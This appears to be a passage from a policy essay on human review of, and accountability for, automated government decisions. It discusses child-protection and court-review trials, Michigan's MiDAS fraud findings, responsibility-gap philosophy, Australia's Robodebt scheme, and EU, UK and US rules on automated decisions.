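The best evidence that people and software can work well together comes from child protection. US child protection workers must decide within minutes which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and they cannot visit every family. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial in one county with 4,681 cases. For randomly chosen families, workers could see a score from 1 to 20 showing the predicted risk that the child would be placed in foster care within two years. Workers could choose whether to look at the score and whether to follow it.

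Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the workers investigated the same share of reports. The workers did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. The algorithm used past child welfare records, while the workers also had the new allegation and often knew about recent changes in the family. Their discussion notes suggest that, with the score, they spent less effort on the family's history and concentrated on what the algorithm did not cover. They also decided in teams of about five, which may have helped.

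The trial shows that software improved the workers' decisions. It didn't directly test whether the workers improved on the software, because no group of cases went to the algorithm alone, which would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimated how well an algorithm would have done alone and concluded that the workers probably did better, but this depends on their modelling and is weaker evidence than the trial itself.

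A glitch in another child protection tool offers more direct evidence that staff can catch errors. For a time, the tool showed call workers some wrong risk scores. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score shown was wrong. The workers had other information about the family, so a score that didn't fit could make them suspicious.

Reviewers also need time. When someone does not respond to a lawsuit, a court can rule for the other side by default, and in Los Angeles only 6% of people sued over a debt respond. Court staff are supposed to check that the creditor's paperwork meets more than a dozen requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that staff have about four minutes per case, with an average file of 55 pages. The researchers audited 188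 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor. In 4% of them, a major defect should have blocked the judgment, and in another 10% the creditor should have received less. In one sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects of the most serious kind. No AI was involved, so people can approve flawed cases even without automation bias.

The researchers then built an AI assistant that assesses each requirement and quotes the passage it relied on, so a reviewer can check the answer without searching the file. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were about 5 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time. The following figures are for three of the seven requirements.

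| Requirement | Student alone | AI alone | Student with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment is proven and recent enough | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address is proven | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Creditor asks for no more than it first claimed | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that students without it would have avoided. Unlike court staff, they had ten minutes per case and a checklist, and few of the cases had serious defects. The trial is good evidence for giving reviewers quotations they can check, but little evidence about whether the court could do without the reviewers.

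According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), an effective reviewer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a mistake, a clear head and the motivation to do the job properly. In the study's workshops, experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The referees in Nevada's plan, with five minutes per ruling, would be under similar time pressure.

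Reviewers sometimes have no power to intervene. In 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Bail judges have full authority and extra information, yet most of them still made decisions worse. Reviewers need both authority and information, but they also have to use the information well, and bail judges rarely learn whether they did.

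### Michigan's fraud findings

The research so far somewhat supports removing reviewers who add little, but Michigan's experience shows the danger of doing so with untested software. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and set penalties, often with no person involved.

An early review found that 93% of the system's fraud findings were wrong. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that it covered only some of the cases, and Associated Press (2017) put the number at 22,427 out of about 53,600. People often cite the 93% as the system's error rate, as University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) does.

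The state finished a fuller review in August 2017, covering 62,784 cases in which the person had not appealed (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The computer alone had settled 40,195 of these cases, and the state reversed the fraud finding in 85% of them. The computer had started the other 22,589 cases and then referred them to an investigator, and the state reversed 44% of those.

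Findings with some human involvement therefore held up much better. It is unclear how much of the gap was due to the investigators, because the computer did not refer cases at random and the two groups may have differed from the start. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. The mistake was accusing them of dishonesty, which brought a penalty.

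A 44% reversal rate is still terrible for cases a person had handled. Part of the explanation is in an interim report on those cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals at that stage, the fraud finding had come from averaging a claimant's wages over a quarter. Suppose a man earned $6,000 in January, lost his job and claimed benefits in February. Averaged over the quarter's 13 weeks, his wages come to about $460 a week, so he appears to have earned money in weeks when he reported none. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. An investigator who accepted the average as evidence would have confirmed the computer's mistake, however carefully she read the file. To discover the mistake, she needed a weekly breakdown of wages from the employer,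 which the agency found hard to obtain.

Since August 2015, only trained staff have been allowed to make fraud findings, and the agency cited this change when it settled a lawsuit over the system (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases*, 2017). The state was refunding more than $20.8 million by August 2017 and later agreed to another settlement of $20 million. Complaints continued after human review became a requirement. In July 2021, Bridge Michigan quoted a lawyer who said he was still getting calls every day from people with similar problems.

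The simple arithmetic also assumes that the agency knows how often its software is wrong, and MiDAS shows that it may not. Suppose the benefits office believes its error rate is 2%, but there is some chance that a hidden fault has pushed it to 50%. The reviewers in the table add 1,740 errors if the rate is 2% and remove 28,500 if it is 50%, so keeping them reduces errors on average once the chance of the hidden fault exceeds about 6%. Review can therefore protect an agency that is wrong about its software, but only if the reviewers can still catch mistakes when the fault appears. Investigators who relied on the same averaged wages as MiDAS could not be counted on to do that.

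### What weak review justifies

When human reviewers get poor results, some people recommend redesigning the review, others dropping it, and others not automating the decision at all. The results alone aren't enough to choose between these recommendations, because each depends on a further claim.

Redesigning the review makes sense if reviewers can get information that the software lacks. Child protection workers had the new allegation, and Michigan's investigators could have had weekly wage data. If reviewers see only the data the software has, better training or a clearer screen is unlikely to help much. Dividing the work may be more promising. For example, the software could handle the family's history while a person assesses the new allegation. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments that divided tasks this way, although those experiments may also have differed in other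 ways.

An agency that drops human review needs evidence that the software is accurate enough by itself and a way to notice if that changes. The bail study comes close to providing that evidence for its city, because it compared the algorithm's choices with real judges' choices over several years. Michigan had neither the evidence nor a way to notice problems. An agency that drops case-by-case review can spend some of the time it saves checking samples of decisions, although it also has a motive to skip these checks and save more time. Such checks would have exposed an 85% reversal rate within weeks.

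Officials often do no better without software, although the case against automating usually assumes they would. In both of Vaccaro's analyses, people using AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The Los Angeles court used no software and still missed all six of the worst defects. Sometimes, though, the objection is to the question the software is used to answer. Michigan's wage records could show that someone had been overpaid, but not whether the person had meant to cheat.

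## Who answers for a wrong decision that no person made?

Michigan's unemployment agency eventually reversed most of its computer's fraud findings and refunded money, but someone it had wrongly accused might still have wanted to know whose fault it was. "Accountability" covers four different demands. In the housing case from the first section, the woman whose redundancy pay the software miscounted could want someone to *blame*, meaning a person who deserves criticism or punishment. She could want an *explanation* of why the department refused her, or *compensation* for losing her flat. She could also want a *correction*, both to her own claim and to the software, so that the next claimant with redundancy pay gets the right decision.

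An institution can correct a wrong decision, compensate the person it harmed, or blame someone for it without doing the other two. A department can pay compensation without blaming anyone, or sack an official and leave the faulty code running. Philosophers have written mostly about blame, but a claimant facing eviction first needs the decision corrected.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

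A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame but nobody meets the usual conditions for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004, writing about machines that learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, restate his argument, which has these steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had knowledge of it and control over it.
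2. A system that learns from its surroundings comes to behave in ways that people can hardly predict or control, if at all.
3. So nobody is responsible for the harm that such a system does.
4. Society must therefore either accept harms for which nobody is responsible or do without learning systems.

One of Matthias's examples is a system that learns to recognise lung cancer in microscope images. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but took much less care to prevent false alarms, which can also do serious harm. They could not have predicted which healthy patient would get a false alarm. But they chose to guard against one kind of error more than the other, so even here people made a decision that someone could criticise.

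*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines a gap more loosely, as a mismatch between how much responsibility people strongly feel someone should bear and how much can fairly be assigned to anyone. By this definition, a gap can exist even when several people are partly to blame. If a storm destroys a house and everyone took reasonable precautions, there is no gap, because nobody seriously thinks a person should be held responsible for the storm.

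Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of four gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame for wrongdoing | A self-driving system has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis |
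| Public accountability | Officials' explanations to the public | A government relies on a private company's system that outsiders struggle to examine |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of the duty to prevent harm, and the will to meet it | Engineers or managers look only at the technical benefits |

Da Silva objects that these problems have different causes and need different remedies. Software that explains its outputs might help the doctor's patient, for example, but it wouldn't give a crash victim anyone to blame. This is a good reason not to expect a single solution, but the longer list is still useful because an agency can fix most of the problems on it without settling what blame requires. It can refuse to buy a system it cannot explain and make a named manager responsible for looking for harm.

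### Is there really a gap?

The most direct reply to Matthias is that whoever chose to deploy the system is responsible for what it does. A drunk driver may have no control over the car when it crashes, but people blame him because he had control when he decided to drink. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) call this the "tracing back strategy". On this view, an earlier choice can make a person responsible even if he lacked knowledge and control at the time of the harm. He need only have foreseen the general kind of harm, such as hitting someone, and not who the victim would be.

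This reply works well against a department that launches software it has barely tested, but it is less conclusive against a careful one. If a department tests its software, finds that it makes fewer mistakes than officials did, and sets up a quick appeal, some claimants will still get wrong refusals. The department knew this would happen but did nothing wrong by choosing the better system, so tracing the harm back leads to a blameless decision. Some philosophers would call this blameless harm and deny that there is any gap in responsibility. That seems right to the extent that the department was careful. The claimant is owed a correction and perhaps compensation, but nobody deserves punishment.

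Another reply is that victims can have a remedy even if nobody is to blame. Courts can make an institution pay without finding that its leaders were personally at fault. Under *strict liability*, whoever runs a dangerous activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. A person can also sue to recover money that someone else had no right to take.

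This reply works for compensation, although vicarious liability still requires that some employee did wrong. It does less to prevent the next mistake. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can expect to avoid blame have less reason to be careful. They also warn against "legal solutionism", the hope that new liability rules will settle the moral and social questions too. The problem is worse in government, where taxpayers fund the compensation and the officials who chose the system may lose nothing.

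Critics also point out that gaps in responsibility existed long before learning machines, which undermines Matthias's claim about their cause. In 1987, nearly 200 people drowned when a ferry sank in the English Channel. An official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts did not find any individual seriously enough at fault for a fitting penalty. Political theorists call this the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible.

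Even a group of three can make a decision that every member opposes. Da Silva describes a three-member committee deciding whether to cut staff pay to fund safety measures. The cut goes ahead only if a majority agrees on each of three separate issues. If each member votes no on a different issue, every member opposes the cut overall, but every issue passes two to one. The cut goes ahead, and all three members can truthfully tell the staff that they were against it.

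The history shows that responsibility gaps can arise without machines, but not that they are harmless or imaginary. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept the history but add that AI makes the problem worse, because it involves more people and its workings are harder to see. Because the problem is old, institutions can use remedies they already have, such as deciding in advance who will answer for a joint decision.

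Mainz and colleagues reject the assumption that responsibility gaps are always bad. They imagine a government choosing between officials and an equally accurate AI system to decide benefit claims. The same number of people wrongly lose money either way, but when an official makes the mistake, the official also becomes responsible for wrongdoing. That can bring punishment and guilt, and they think it is bad for the official even if nobody ever finds out. To support this, they imagine a parent whose daughter is in hospital after a fight in which one person attacked and the other acted in self-defence. The parent would hope that the daughter was not the attacker, even if the truth could never come out.

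One objection is that automation also deprives officials of credit for getting decisions right. Mainz and colleagues answer that avoiding wrongdoing can matter more than earning credit. They present this as only one reason to automate, and accept that most real gaps may still be worth avoiding.

The argument is sound within its limits, but it matters little in practice. It assumes that the officials and the software are equally accurate, which ignores that one purpose of blame is to make people more careful. The benefit also goes to the official, and a claimant who wrongly loses her housing gains nothing from knowing that nobody feels guilty about it.

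### When the reviewer takes the blame

A common way to avoid a responsibility gap is to keep a human in the loop, so that someone can always be held to account. But if that person has no real control, they can be unfairly blamed for a failure they could not prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the system and the organisation behind it.

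The referees in Nevada's plan, who would have five minutes to review each unemployment ruling, could easily end up in this position. A referee could sign a wrong ruling without having had time to read the transcript. By Matthias's test of knowledge and control, much of the blame would then belong to whoever set the five-minute limit.

But a machine's advice doesn't excuse every reviewer. The bail judges in the previous section had full authority to depart from the algorithm and more information than it had, so it is fair to criticise a judge who overrode it carelessly. Anyone investigating a bad decision should ask what the reviewer could see, how long she had, and what would have happened if she had said no.

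People who want someone to blame may not wait for an inquiry. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing the philosopher John Danaher, note that the desire for a scapegoat can grow when there is no proper target for blame. A reviewer who signed the file is an obvious scapegoat.

### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, is a good test of these arguments, because several official bodies have investigated who was responsible for it. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019.

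The scheme relied on *income averaging*, the same kind of calculation that caused many of Michigan's false fraud findings. The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of federal officials, explains the method in its *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024). The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits. As in Michigan, people who had stopped working before they claimed could appear to have hidden earnings.

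The average is accurate only for people who earn the same amount all year, so a mismatch was at best a reason to look further. Staff at Centrelink, the benefits agency, used to investigate, and had legal powers to obtain payslips and bank statements on a person's behalf. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. The system automatically applied the average and raised a debt if they couldn't disprove it, even when they had never received the letter asking for evidence.

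The government then took money from people's later benefit payments, tax refunds and bank accounts. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The judge noted many documented cases of deaths connected to one of these debts.

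Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began, according to a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023 and is quoted in the court's judgment. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not comply with the law, which required a person's actual income in each fortnight. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the government would need to change the law. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It said that no new law was needed and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

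Scott Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, had called for savings and said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The Royal Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he never asked why the legal advice seemed to have reversed.

The government had several later chances to stop. A tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. The Royal Commission concluded that by early 2017 the scheme was apparently unfair and probably illegal, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. The Commission also found that during that time Alan Tudge, then the minister in charge, abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to distract from criticism.

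### Who answered for it

De Silva's *Robodebt scandal* recounts that the scheme ended in 2019, the year it was declared unlawful. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024) states that in 2020 the government cancelled all debts based on averaging, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised. A class action brought victims A$112 million in 2021. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes that sum as interest on the money the government had taken, with legal costs included.

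The Royal Commission's report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in the Attorney-General's Department's *Questions without notice*). The inquiry also made public thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had not seen when they settled. The documents supported a much more serious claim, misfeasance in public office. To win it, victims would have had to prove that particular officials knew their actions were unlawful and likely to cause harm, or were recklessly indifferent to both.

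The government agreed to a new settlement in September 2025, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026. The settlement provides A$475 million in compensation, and The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, the government admits no liability, and no court tried the misfeasance claim.

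Eligible victims can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on their category, or ask for an individual assessment, which can lead to a payment of up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Some relatives of people who died can also claim. Services Australia expects fixed payments to go out by March 2027 and individual ones to begin in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme started (*New robodebt class action settlement*, updated October 2026).

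Officials have faced fewer consequences. The APSC inquiry examined 16 current and former officials and found that 12 had broken the public service's code of conduct, 97 times in all. Only four of the 12 were still public servants when their cases ended, and their penalties ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion. The commission had no legal power to punish those who had left, although it said some of them might have been dismissed had they stayed.

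The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate, as The Nightly's *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* reported. The NACC opened an investigation in April 2025 and published its findings in March 2026. NACC (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, in 2017.

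Neither will face prosecution as a result. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that there was too little admissible evidence, partly because criminal courts cannot use key admissions that the investigation obtained. The NACC cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct. It blamed federal departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. This view is more lenient than the Royal Commission's, but the two bodies were answering different questions, since a minister can fail in his duty to ask without being corrupt.

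### Was Robodebt a responsibility gap?

Matthias's argument does not fit Robodebt. The system did not learn; it applied a simple, fixed rule, and anyone who understood the rule could predict that it would go wrong for people with irregular earnings. Officials also kept control of it. The Royal Commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, said the system would stay as it was until "the rules were changed by way of human intervention". People had both the knowledge and the control that blame requires, and the inquiries readily identified individuals who deserved it.

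The problem of many hands fits much better. The APSC inquiry concluded that no single person was accountable for the scheme's design and delivery, and that many individual failings had combined. Senior officials repeatedly blamed their peers, superiors and junior staff. Many said they had been too busy to pay proper attention to the risks. The inquiry rejected that excuse, saying that leaders who delegate a task remain accountable for it. If it had accepted their account, junior staff could have become the moral crumple zone.

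The institution was unable to respond to what its own people knew. It took more than four years to correct the error, despite the lawyers' warning and the tribunal's rulings. A full explanation came only in 2023, after a change of government and an inquiry with access to internal documents. Victims could at least always sue the Commonwealth. The judge thought it would have been "smooth sailing" to hold the Commonwealth liable for its officials' actions, if victims could prove that the officials had committed the wrong.

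Much of Robodebt's harm came from officials' decisions to treat an estimate as a debt, to stop collecting payslips and to make recipients prove their innocence. A defender of Matthias could answer that Robodebt was old technology and that a learning system would have been different. If the department had trained a model to estimate each person's debt, nobody could have pointed to one unlawful line of arithmetic, and the lawyers might have taken longer to find the flaw. But officials would still have made the same harmful decisions, which don't depend on what kind of software produces the number. A true responsibility gap in government decisions is therefore probably rarer than the philosophical debate suggests.

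It is harder to tell whether Australia has fixed the institution. The Australian Government has accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) saw no need to add its own. However, the legal scholar Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the new measures protect individuals better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such schemes. His criticism is plausible because Robodebt came from pressure to find savings, and that pressure could return under any government.

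### Can AI make agencies easier to question?

People affected by Robodebt could not easily tell how the government had calculated their debts, and some scholars think AI could help with that kind of problem. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that modern government has become too complicated for courts, legislators and the public to oversee. In his example, changing one number, the American limit on fine-particle air pollution, took three years, and officials had to process 700,000 comments and publish a 200-page introduction to the rule. AI could translate such records into plain language, identify the assumptions behind a decision, and let outsiders question the whole file with little effort.

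Caputo distinguishes understanding why an agency made a decision from knowing who is responsible for it. He proposes three legal changes to support both. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests and versions. If an update in effect changed the rule a system applies, the agency would have to follow the same legal process as for changing the rule openly. And courts would defer to an agency for properly auditing its systems rather than for its general expertise.

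A requirement like the one for updates might have exposed Robodebt early, because switching from payslips to averages changed the rule even though the Cabinet proposal stated that there was no change. An AI tool comparing the February and March documents would probably have detected this. But ministers already had the February document and could have spotted the contradiction themselves. The public had neither document, so a better reading tool would not have helped them.

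AI-written reasons are a further problem because the program that writes an explanation may not be the one that made the decision, and a language model can write a fluent justification for almost any result. In the housing case, it might write that the claimant's income was over the limit without mentioning that her redundancy pay was counted as ordinary wages. That detail would let her find the mistake.

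Agencies should build each explanation from a record of the inputs and rules that the system used. An auditor could check this by changing an input, such as a payslip, and seeing whether the decision and the stated reason change together. Even then, the agency loses a check on its decisions when no official writes the reasons, because an official who has to justify a refusal in writing may discover that she can't.

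### Should the AI itself be liable?

A more radical proposal is to make the AI system legally answerable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can split up as it likes. A society could give an AI system a duty to pay for harm without giving it a right to vote, and without having to decide whether it is conscious.

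Leibo and colleagues' main example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, the victim has nobody to sue. They compare the agent to a ship. Shipowners are often far away or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a court seize the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

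This could be useful for agents that have no owner, or whose owner nobody can find. The comparison is weaker in other cases. A ship is valuable and has to come into port, whereas an agent may hold little money and its software may be easy to copy. If a company could make its agent the only defendant, it could give the agent almost no money and leave victims with nothing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also object that proposals for "electronic personhood" can neglect human moral responsibility, or fail to say how people's own practices should change.

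The proposal would do little for people wronged by a government agency, since the agency already owns the system and can be sued. Robodebt's victims always had a defendant able to pay them, but until the Royal Commission they lacked the documents to prove what government officials had known.

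## What does the law require when no person decides?

Robodebt's victims had to rely on general law about debts and official misconduct, which helped them only after they had been harmed. Several governments also have rules written for automated decisions, which apply before a decision is made or when it takes effect. These rules differ most in what triggers them. Some apply only when no person took part, so an institution can avoid them by having someone sign the decision. Others depend on how much the software contributed, regardless of who signed.

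### The European right

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out three conditions for the right to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of housing benefit meets all three if no caseworker looks at it.

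The word "right" suggests that a claimant has to object, but the CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition, which an organisation can breach even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

A benefits department would normally need the second exception, because a claimant has no contract with the state and can't easily refuse consent. An EU country can therefore let the department decide claims without human involvement, but only under a law that at least lets claimants obtain human intervention afterwards, give their side and challenge the decision. That law must also require the department to use sound statistical methods and guard against errors and discrimination. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records,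 face further limits.

The department must also tell the claimant that it makes automated decisions and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that this means explaining how the organisation actually used someone's data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. In the housing case, a proper explanation should include the monthly income the software used, so that the woman could see it had counted her redundancy pay.

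### When a score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually called the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked what data the agency held and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

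If the court had accepted this, she could not have got a full explanation from anyone. The lender had made the decision but didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score, and SCHUFA claimed to have decided nothing. The CJEU instead ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant had a poor score. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the German court still had to decide whether the score had determined this refusal, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA met the GDPR's other requirements.

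The SCHUFA ruling also makes it risky for a department to rely on signatures to avoid Article 22 if its officials sign whatever the software recommends. Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, describes automated processing in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* as processing "without human intervention". Read literally, that would exclude any case an official signs. The ruling concerned two separate organisations, so a court would have to extend it to a caseworker and software in the same office, but the CJEU's worry about circumvention applies there too. European regulators' guidance already says that token involvement doesn't count and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

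A court could look at how often officials override the software, but that rate can mislead. The bail judges who often overrode recommendations to detain were clearly making their own decisions. A caseworker who accepts 99% of outputs may be signing without reading, or may be carefully checking software that is nearly always right. To tell the difference, the court would need to know what she read and how long she spent on it.

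### Will Article 22 change?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. One change would have reworded Article 22 to say that automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to giving up the existing prohibition with limited exceptions. The conditions would have looked similar, but courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, so the wording could affect close cases.

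National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted the restructuring. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop it. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), still describes Article 22 as a right with exceptions, but clarifies that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. That would help lenders and insurers but make little difference to benefit claims.

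None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), but negotiations on the final text can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). On 17 November, Turki still described the GDPR changes as proposals (*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, 2026).

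### The AI Act: oversight without proof that it works

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than the individual decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the developer, must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer, here the benefits department, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

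Neither article requires a person to approve each benefit decision. A department could comply with a human on the loop, as long as the supervisor had real power to step in.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU separated the AI Act changes from the rest of the omnibus to postpone them in time, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Parliament approved the changes in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and they took effect in July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

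Even then, nobody will have to prove that oversight works. A provider must test its software and state how accurate it is. Whether review helps depends on how many errors the overseers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly change, but neither the provider nor the department has to measure this.

The Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that the duty will achieve much. The duty falls on the provider, although some causes of the bias lie in how the deployer organises work and motivates staff. It is also hard to enforce, because showing that an overseer trusted the machine too much usually requires knowing the right answer. They suggest that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to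 current research on automation bias. Even so, awareness may not be enough. In an experiment by the European Commission, professionals followed a discriminatory adviser as readily as a fair one, despite a warning.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance*, add that the Act lacks rules on how organisations should run oversight and how long it should last. A regulator could reasonably read "effectively" as already requiring results, but the Act sets no catch rate or other measure. A department could cite its training records and a working stop button as evidence of effective oversight even if its overseers had never stopped anything.

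The Act's preamble also excludes older kinds of software that only apply rules written by people, so the Act would probably not cover Robodebt's income averaging or a simple rule that adds up a payslip. Article 22 does not exclude such software, because it covers any kind of automated processing of personal data.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been able to let software alone make significant decisions, provided they give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. A British council could therefore automate a refusal based on a payslip without meeting one of the EU's three exceptions, but would have less freedom with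 a disability claim based on medical records.

The British text is stricter than the EU's on token reviewers, though. Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions* reproduces the new definition, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. A claimant should therefore keep her safeguards even if a caseworker signs the refusal without reading it. But ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so a government short of caseworkers could lower the standard without passing a new Act.

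### American policy and the Homeland Security dispute

The US has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR's Article 22. Federal agencies instead follow M-25-21, the OMB memorandum whose "principal basis" test determines which systems are high-impact. The memorandum doesn't bind the states, so Michigan could run MiDAS again without breaching it, although other laws would apply.

For high-impact systems, the required safeguards include an impact assessment, staff training, and a chance for affected people to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them. The safeguards also do not apply if the agency decides that a system is not high-impact, as the Department of Homeland Security has done for several immigration enforcement tools that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact.

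Froude (2026), a research analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that the Department of Homeland Security is exploiting a loophole. She says officials cannot review an AI output without being influenced by it, because the system has already filtered what they see. Her clearest example is the Autonomous Surveillance Tower, which scans the border, classifies whether an object is likely to be a person, and alerts agents. They can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

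Froude quotes the department's explanation that the AI "merely alerts" agents when it detects something it has learned to recognise. More generally, the department says it does not rely fully on these tools' outputs when it makes decisions or acts. A sensible argument for this position is that an agent who arrives can see whether a person or a cow caused the alert, and still has to decide whether to stop or arrest anyone. If every device that showed officials where to look counted as high-impact, the label could cover simple motion sensors and lose much of its value.

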